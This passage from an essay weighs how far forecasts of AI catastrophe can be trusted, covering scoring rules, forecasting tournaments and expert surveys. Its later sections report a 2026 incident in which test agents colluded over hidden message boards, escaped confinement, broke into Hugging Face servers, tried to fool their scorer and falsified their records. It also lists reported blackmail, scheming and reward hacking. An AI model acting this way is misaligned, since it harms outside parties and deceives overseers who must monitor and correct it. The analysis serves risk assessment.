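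Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that neither method works for extinction caused by AI. They accept that a unique event can have a probability in principle. But they object that governments would use these estimates to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, and a government owes an explanation to the people it burdens.

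### Past cases, theory and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past cases, deduce the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

To count cases, she needs a reference class, the set of past cases from which she takes a base rate. A car insurer can use drivers in the same city, and choosing different data might change the estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. Political forecasters have a wider choice of reference classes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades measuring the accuracy of forecasts, notes that in 2015 a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

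For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Alexander's two base rates, one near 0% and the other near 100%, show how much the choice of reference class matters.

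Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation either, but scientists can estimate the risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. Suppose, with invented figures, that impacts of a certain energy happen once a century and that impacts with ten times the energy are ten times rarer. If a global catastrophe takes a million times the energy, the risk is about one in a million per century.

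This works because large and small asteroids obey the same physics. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it. Some researchers have tried to calculate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption far shakier than those in the asteroid model, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of AI.

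One reader of the essay pointed out another difference. An astronomer can estimate how often asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody tried to deflect them. But AI poses no risk without human action, and the companies that build it also work on controlling it, partly because customers want products that follow instructions. A probability of AI catastrophe therefore includes a guess about how well people will respond. Two forecasters may agree about the technology and still give different probabilities because one expects better precautions.

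The remaining basis for such a probability is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would believe them without evidence, and stating it as a percentage wouldn't make it more credible.

### Is the chess argument the missing theory?

In chess, the argument from a superior agent works much like the asteroid model, because Elo's formula can forecast a game between two players who have never met. To apply the same reasoning to AI, a forecaster needs to know how large the AI's advantage would be, how much people's head start is worth, and what the AI would want, none of which she has measured.

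The chess argument is therefore at most a theory of one step. It is like calculating the damage an asteroid of a given size would do without having counted any asteroids. The damage calculation is also better supported, because physicists can check parts of it against nuclear tests, while nobody has checked the chess argument in an open-ended contest for control of the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of AI as an opponent. Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their position as a comparison with electricity, and quotes their objection to visions of the future that treat AI as "akin to a separate species". If AI remains a tool that people use, they won't face a superior opponent. But people who expect catastrophe predict that some AI will stop being just a tool, and the comparison with electricity can't refute that prediction by itself.

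Readers argued about this under the essay on AI Snake Oil, as the authors' blog was then known. One of them gave five steps to a takeover:

- People build artificial general intelligence within a century (95%).
- They build powerful agents before controlling them becomes easy (65%).
- Control of some very powerful agent fails (20%).
- Such agents are able to take over (50%).
- No well-behaved AI stops them (15%).

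The product is about 0.9%. Another reader objected to the fourth step, saying he could predict a loss to Deep Blue without predicting its moves. Even if this made the step certain, the total would only double, to about 1.9%. The argument doesn't help with the last step, because a human advised by an equally strong chess program is no longer the weaker side. On that step, the second reader answered that a battle between superintelligences might leave the world uninhabitable.

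### How to score a forecast

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate could still point to her record, which is commonly measured with the logarithmic score or the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so the best possible score is 0 and worse forecasts have more negative scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between her probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

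| Probability given | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.61 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | −0.05 | −3.00 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| 99.9% | −0.001 | −6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that, in practice, neither score can be used to detect someone who exaggerates small risks. Forecasters F and G each predict a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G gives 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor find that, for a 95% chance that F has the better average score, each forecaster must make around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

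G makes mistakes only about events with a true probability below 1%, and only one event in a hundred is of that kind. Even then the mistakes cost very little. Let ε be G's minimum, 0.01. Averaged over all events, F's advantage d is

d ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025 with the logarithmic score, and d ≈ ε³/3 ≈ 0.0000003 with the Brier score.

Luck matters far more. The score of a single forecast has a standard deviation s of about 0.5 with the logarithmic score and 0.2 with the Brier score. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the number of forecasts that each must make is roughly

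N = 2 × (1.64 × s / d)².

This gives about two trillion for the Brier score, close to the paper's figure, and about two billion for the logarithmic score, twenty times the paper's figure. The difference arises because the paper's figures include only the powers of ε (1/ε⁶ for Brier and 1/ε⁴ for logarithmic) and omit the constants.

The numbers are so large mainly because F and G predict different events, so one can be luckier than the other. In a tournament, people usually answer the same questions. If F and G did too, they would give identical forecasts on 99 questions in 100, and luck on those questions would not affect the difference between their scores. About a hundred thousand questions would then be enough under either score, or about a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1%.

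Catching a gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, we should be suspicious, because that would occur only about 5% of the time if the forecasts were right. So exaggerated small risks can be detected, although Narayanan and Kapoor claim otherwise. But nobody has 300 questions that resemble extinction by AI and will be settled soon, and a good record on other rare events might not carry over.

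### What changes when the claim is 95%?

Overconfidence at 95% is quick to detect. Suppose someone assigns 95% to each of ten unrelated claims that each have only a 50% chance of being true. There is about a 95% chance that at least three will turn out false. If each claim really were 95% likely, that chance would be only about 1%.

The same difficulty applies to probabilities of catastrophe very close to 1, because they imply a very small probability of survival. Telling whether a forecaster should say 99.99% or 99% is exactly as hard as telling whether they should say 0.01% or 1%. Yampolskiy's figure of over 99% is in this range.

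A person who puts catastrophe at 95% could therefore earn some trust by making other bold predictions about AI and getting nearly all of them right, but she would still have to show that those predictions drew on the same skill. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. His record wouldn't persuade anyone, because elections are nothing like alien landings. The extinction forecast itself can't add to her record, because nobody would be left to score it if it came true.

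They also argue that the logarithmic score tempts people to exaggerate small risks, because someone who gives an event a probability of 0 loses infinitely many points if it happens. They conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. They correct this in a footnote, since the score rewards reporting the average. If a forecaster thinks 0.01% and 2% are equally likely to be right, her best report is about 1%, which is also the fair price for a bet. Near 100%, the same penalty discourages exaggeration, because someone who says 99.9% and is wrong loses many points.

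### Doubts about low estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect estimates of the risk to be too high. People tend to become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world. Within the AI safety community, a high estimate can be a sign of commitment to the cause. Forecasting as a hobby also attracts people who already worry about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, and those people are the ones citing high estimates.

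That may be a good rule for making laws, but it only settles who has to justify a restriction, not how large the risk is. The essay also says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on AI Snake Oil, asked how anyone could be confident of this if forecasts are so unreliable. He agreed that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be helpful if it is high.

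Narayanan and Kapoor don't entirely avoid numbers themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist and put her probability of doom at 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. That would put the boundary near 0.015%, and a probability that small needs as much justification as a large one.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that numbers make people accountable. Everyone who argues about policy makes claims about the future, and words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. A number lets others see what someone believes and how new evidence changes it. For example, the Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% two weeks before the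 February 2022 invasion, while some news outlets were still publishing articles that said it wouldn't happen.

Her AI example also shows, unintentionally, that stating probabilities as numbers lets others find mistakes that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. Since 1% of one in a thousand is one in a hundred thousand, the sceptic's current estimate should already be at least ten times higher.

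Numerical probabilities help people find contradictions and notice when a forecaster changes her mind, but they can't show that a consistent forecaster is right. People learned within three months whether Russia would invade Ukraine, whereas a forecast about 2100 can go unchecked for the rest of the forecaster's life.

### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt to get careful estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers offered prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

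The outcomes of the distant questions, some set in 2100, won't be known in time to award prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for them. Each participant earned points by predicting what other participants would say. In earlier studies, for example on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts about as good as those from ordinary scoring. But it rewards agreement with other people, who may all be wrong.

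Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the medians for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The other figures in the table are for extinction.

| Forecast for AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, lower quartile | 0.25% | close to 0% |
| Extinction, median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, upper quartile | 12% | 1% |
| More than a tenth of people die, median | 12% | 2.13% |

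A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero. Neither question covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, so both groups might give higher probabilities for catastrophe as defined here.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that some of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is and had little to do with AI.

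The choice of participants also affected the medians. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Estimates can also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, people's estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it used percentages. One of the Institute's staff expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, but the tournament included no test of this.

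*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people defended their initial views because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated how worried others were. This fits the suggestion, but the same would be true of someone who sincerely expected AI to become dangerous only after a few more years. The superforecasters also faced just as little risk of embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100.

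### Why the two sides disagreed

The Institute then asked whether more time and better discussion would bring the two sides closer to agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week study in 2023 with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

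The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy almost non-existent for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

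The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass people at over 95% of economically important mental work. But they disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

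The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore had more doubt about disaster coming soon than about it coming at all. Some also found their own low figures alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

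Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. They note that the two sides would probably already disagree less if any single question could settle their dispute.

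The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps and wanted demonstrations. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after people arrived. The worried group trusts arguments like the one from a superior agent and the sceptics don't, which helps to explain why repeating it changed so few minds.

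### Who was right about the near future?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

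| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four may have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would then have been wrong about all four results, so together they could be worth little more as evidence than one result, with a ratio between two and four.

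Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and AI happened to progress quickly.

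Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk.

A correlation near zero among 169 people, based on 38 questions that included weapons and energy, is only weak evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant to the risk from AI. But nobody can cite this record to show that either the worried people or the sceptics forecast better. A good record can also mislead, because the rule that predicts no change would give human extinction a probability of zero and still be right in every year before it happened.

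### Estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a median alone leaves out both. By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a greater impact than they had the previous summer, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

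The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest figures on catastrophe, from a survey in May and June 2026. Experts answered questions about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They had to assume either slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, or rapid progress, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

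| Median expert's probability of such a catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The column for rapid progress is the closest thing in these surveys to an expert estimate of the risk from a superior agent. Even in that column, the median expert gives a 90% chance that no such catastrophe happens this century. The question leaves out a peaceful but permanent loss of control and includes disasters in which most people survive and recover, so the estimate could be too low or too high for catastrophe as defined here.

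To get an overall figure, we would need to know how likely rapid progress is. The panel has forecast which kind of progress will happen, but its members were asked to predict how others would judge it. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported their answers as ordinary probabilities and later had to revise its report, according to readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Different definitions of catastrophe can make estimates look further apart than they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. The survey's threshold for catastrophe was a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, so its results conflict less than they seem to with the panel's 1% by 2030. The Institute's panel also thinks smaller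 disasters are likely. Its median expert gives a 62% chance, and its median superforecaster a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050.

### What a short-term record can show

A good record on short-term forecasts is evidence about the parts of the argument that resemble the questions forecast. Someone who repeatedly predicts AI's progress correctly deserves more trust about when a superior agent will exist. Many sceptics in the 2023 study expected AI's worst effects only after several centuries, so if AI keeps advancing sooner than they expected, they have a reason to move some of their 30% probability for the next thousand years into this century. The record is much weaker evidence about what such an agent would want, or whether people could stop it.

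A reader who trusts the two groups in that study equally would average 20% and 0.12% and get about 10%. If she trusts the worried group twice as much as the sceptics because of the forecasts of AI progress, she gets about 13%, and if she trusts the sceptics twice as much, about 7%. To get below 1%, she would have to be about 96% sure that the sceptics' figure is the right one to use, and a record of 38 short-term questions can't justify that much confidence. A weighted average of the two medians can't exceed 20%, so a reader who puts the risk at 95% has to rely on the argument itself.

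## Do today's AI systems provide evidence for or against the argument?

Anyone who relies on the argument should be able to say what it implies about today's AI systems. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares don't say. They call a theory about AI's goals "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none about the weaker systems that come first, though they accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about AI long before chatbots, foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to act friendly. When new evidence seemed to challenge their theory, the two said the theory had fit that evidence all along.

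### Six kinds of bad behaviour

The nearest thing to empirical support that Barnett and colleagues found is a list in the book's online supplement:

- In tests, Claude Opus 4, a model made by the company Anthropic, resorted to blackmail, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left itself messages.
- Several companies' models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
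- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusions, psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would behave this way if training gave them alien drives that mostly but not entirely coincide with being helpful. They contrast this explanation with the theory that it's easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the list is distinctly human, since Hitler was a person and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

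The list is evidence against the theory that niceness is easy, but it doesn't show whether the AIs' drives are human or alien. People have already done nearly every bad thing an AI could do through a computer. If that is enough to make the behaviour human, it's hard to imagine what AI behaviour would count as alien, so the critics' theory is also hard to refute.

### How much should an observation count?

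The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable it is if one theory is true than if a rival theory is true. It tells us how far to change our odds:

new odds = old odds × P(observation, if the first theory is true) / P(observation, if the second is true)

Suppose one simplified theory is that today's training methods would give a superior agent dangerous goals, and another is that they would give it safe ones. A forecaster puts 20% on the first theory, which is odds of 1 to 4. The probabilities in the next two examples are invented.

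Suppose a model cheats on a test in a way that makes headlines. The forecaster had thought there was a 95% chance of this happening within the year if the first theory was true, and an 85% chance if the second was, because companies run so many tests that some model was bound to find a shortcut. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so her probability for the first theory rises from 20% to 22%.

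Now suppose that an AI doing ordinary office work, with nobody testing or provoking it, secretly copies itself to another company's computers and lies to the staff who ask about it. She gave this a 10% chance under the first theory and 1% under the second. Because it is ten times as likely under the first theory, her probability for that theory rises from 20% to 71%.

If the year passes without such an event, the ratio is 0.90/0.99, and her probability for the theory falls from 20% to 18.5%. One quiet year has to reassure her, but only slightly. Anyone who would count the event as evidence for the theory must also count its absence as evidence against it, or they break the rules of probability. Barnett and colleagues are right to object when people don't do this.

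### What quiet use can show

Barnett and colleagues think the reassuring evidence is already strong. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, often after giving it new tools, and they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's claim to be friendly is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it until it said so. Harms thinks that no existing AI is aligned, and that they look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm. He writes that he wouldn't believe language models were aligned even if everything seemed fine. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues adds that some dangers, such as deceiving the developers during training, may appear only in very capable systems. The commenter complains that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a weaker system,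 people dismiss the experiment as a toy.

The strength of the evidence from use without incident depends on how a dangerous AI would behave. A clumsy one might reveal itself in one conversation in a million. The chance of ten million conversations in a row without incident would then be about 1 in 22,000, so such a record would practically rule out a clumsy AI. A patient one, which misbehaves only when it could win, would never reveal itself in a chat. If the forecaster divides her 20% probability that the AI is dangerous equally between the two kinds, use without incident cannot lower that probability below about 11%.

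A patient AI would also have to judge correctly when it could win. As AIs become more capable, we might expect some of them to try too early. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who put the risk at 2.6%, expects near misses of this kind and thinks people would probably respond by shutting the AI down.

Yudkowsky and Soares put less hope in such warnings. They argue that all safety tests take place before an AI is able to kill everyone, but the methods have to work on the first try once it can. Kraus reports their comparison with a spacecraft that engineers have tested only on Earth and expect to survive near Mars, but he doesn't see why they expect such a clean break between the two periods. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage, and they compare the AIs in it to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which can't take over the world. These AIs could resist control in some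 circumstances, but people would have time to notice and correct problems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and called it a "warning shot". Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. They published their results on the same day as OpenAI's account, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

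The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI has to use a given flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. To measure their full ability, it gave them fewer safeguards than the models it sells have. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model.

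Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

Some agents that couldn't solve their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, so they began large joint projects to learn about the scorer and fool it.

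One of these projects led them to Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. The effort was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were worried about, so they could have passed by submitting the data they already had.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise how significant this was.

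Kraus had criticised the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for assuming that the AI's developer does no real safety testing and that intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. He thought society would be more alert. OpenAI did test its agents, but its system for monitoring their reasoning wasn't running during this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The delay in detecting the agents' behaviour makes Kraus's criticism less convincing, although OpenAI discovered the cause within days and shut the agents down.

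### What were the agents trying to do?

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents wanted information about the scorer. They used an AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. The investigators warn that it was often hard to tell these motives apart and that they had no time to check the classifications in detail. Early accounts assumed that the agents wanted the answers. Scott Alexander took this view in July in *The Hugging Face Incident*, as did the AI critic Gary Marcus in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. OpenAI still names the search for solutions as a primary driver.

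In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither account describes a plan to take power from people. But the agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

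Some agents refused to take part. Others joined the group but kept to some limits. When one suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating a person, and the first agent complied.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% succeeded in small tests. Their aim was to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. However, people would read the same records.

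These findings are preliminary. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

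Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR thinks such investigations should establish both, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These questions matter more than the details of the attack for judging the probability of catastrophe, because the answers could be much stronger evidence.

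### Had anyone forecast this?

Pueyo, in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, calls the Hugging Face break-in "exactly what doomers predicted" and infers that their other predictions are now more likely to come true. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, also considers the break-in inevitable in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*.

People forecast parts of the general pattern in advance, so calling those parts predictable is not just hindsight. Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined, and Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI would try to acquire resources. About ten years ago, OpenAI published the example of a program that was supposed to finish a boat race but went round in circles, collecting the same points again and again. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers didn't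 intend. Barnett and colleagues listed reward hacking among the most plausible future risks from AI in the essay in which they dismissed the case for catastrophe. The cheating alone is therefore weak evidence for either side.

The agents' interest in resources is better evidence for instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared computer systems or login details. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and looked for access and information that might help the group.

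Several agents ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to obtain information for the others, although the same theory might lead us to expect them to protect themselves. This doesn't refute the theory, in which survival is only a means to a goal, and some of these agents believed they had already failed their own tasks. But it shows that a forecaster can't assume an AI will put its own survival first.

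In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had been very wrong about beforehand: the number of agents, how much they communicated, their goals, their willingness to make sacrifices for each other, and their efforts to falsify records.

These agents didn't achieve their goal, unlike a superior chess player, whose win we can predict even though we can't predict the moves. They escaped their confinement, but in the period that the investigators studied they never found a general way to fool the scorer. The incident is evidence about the goals that training produces and about how well companies confine their agents, but it doesn't show that an AI would win a conflict with humanity.

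A forecaster can weigh a mixed case like this one by estimating the probability of each part in order, assuming the earlier parts have happened. The table does this for the two theories about training, again with invented probabilities.

| What happened | If training gives dangerous goals | If training gives safe goals | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company's systems to pass a test | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
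| They recognise that this is out of bounds, but most carry on | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| They make little effort to deceive people | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| All three | 19% | 13% | 1.5 |

Her probability rises from 20% to 27%. If she had left out the agents' lack of interest in deceiving people, the ratio would have been 3 and her probability would have risen to 43%.

### Would it happen in ordinary use?

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that combined three unusual conditions: impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a very long time, and messages that led them away from their goals. OpenAI later measured how often its models would break into computer systems during the same kind of test, but using the instructions and software that its customers use. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. Marcus also stresses that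 the released product would have had guardrails, though he still finds the break-in disconcerting.

Even after a hundredfold reduction, the number of incidents depends on how often agents face the same temptation. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of the agents in a test would break into outside systems, and that the safeguards reduce this to 0.02%. A million equally tempting tasks would still produce 200 break-ins. Most customers don't ask for anything like an impossible hacking task, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. But the safeguards help only where a company uses them, and in July OpenAI hadn't applied them to its internal tests.

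OpenAI's findings also make the incident look less like an outlier. During training that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe forbidden parts of its environment became more common, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

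*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a response on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly ordinary. But if the cause is something as ordinary as a badly chosen reward, developers can fix it. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Barnett and colleagues expect this kind of correction to keep AI safe. They point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company found problems once the models were in use and corrected them.

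### Observations that could move the odds

Both sides have said enough to suggest what future evidence would favour them. The table turns their claims into tests.

| What to check | Result that would favour the case for catastrophe | Result that would count against it | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with the safeguards that customers get | They still break into outside systems | They stay within their tasks, even as they become more capable | OpenAI |
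| Whom the agents try to deceive | The people who supervise them | Only automatic scorers, or nobody | Wijk and colleagues |
| Corrections that worked on earlier models | They fail on more capable ones | They keep working | Barnett and colleagues |
| Ability to run secretly inside an AI company by the end of February 2027 | Agents succeed in a supervised trial | Agents try hard and fail | Cotra |
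| People's response to near misses | Developers carry on much as before | Developers shut down dangerous systems until they can make them safe | Bentham's Bulldog |

The date comes from Cotra's forecast, in August 2026, that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", by which she means copies of an AI that keep running inside a company without the company's knowledge. She fears that such agents could recruit more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled its AI development. She also writes that the July incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover, which describes the incident's severity, not the probability of a takeover.

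Her forecast is hard to check by waiting for news, because a successful rogue deployment would stay hidden. A supervised trial would be more informative. If agents tried hard and failed, that would count against her forecast about their abilities, but it would provide little evidence about what they would choose to do without supervision.

Whether corrections work on stronger models is the evidence most relevant to the dispute between Barnett and colleagues and Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares expect safety methods to fail once an AI is powerful enough to win, so a long series of successes before then would be consistent with their theory. To make it easier to test, they would have to say which failures they expect in weaker systems and how likely each one is.
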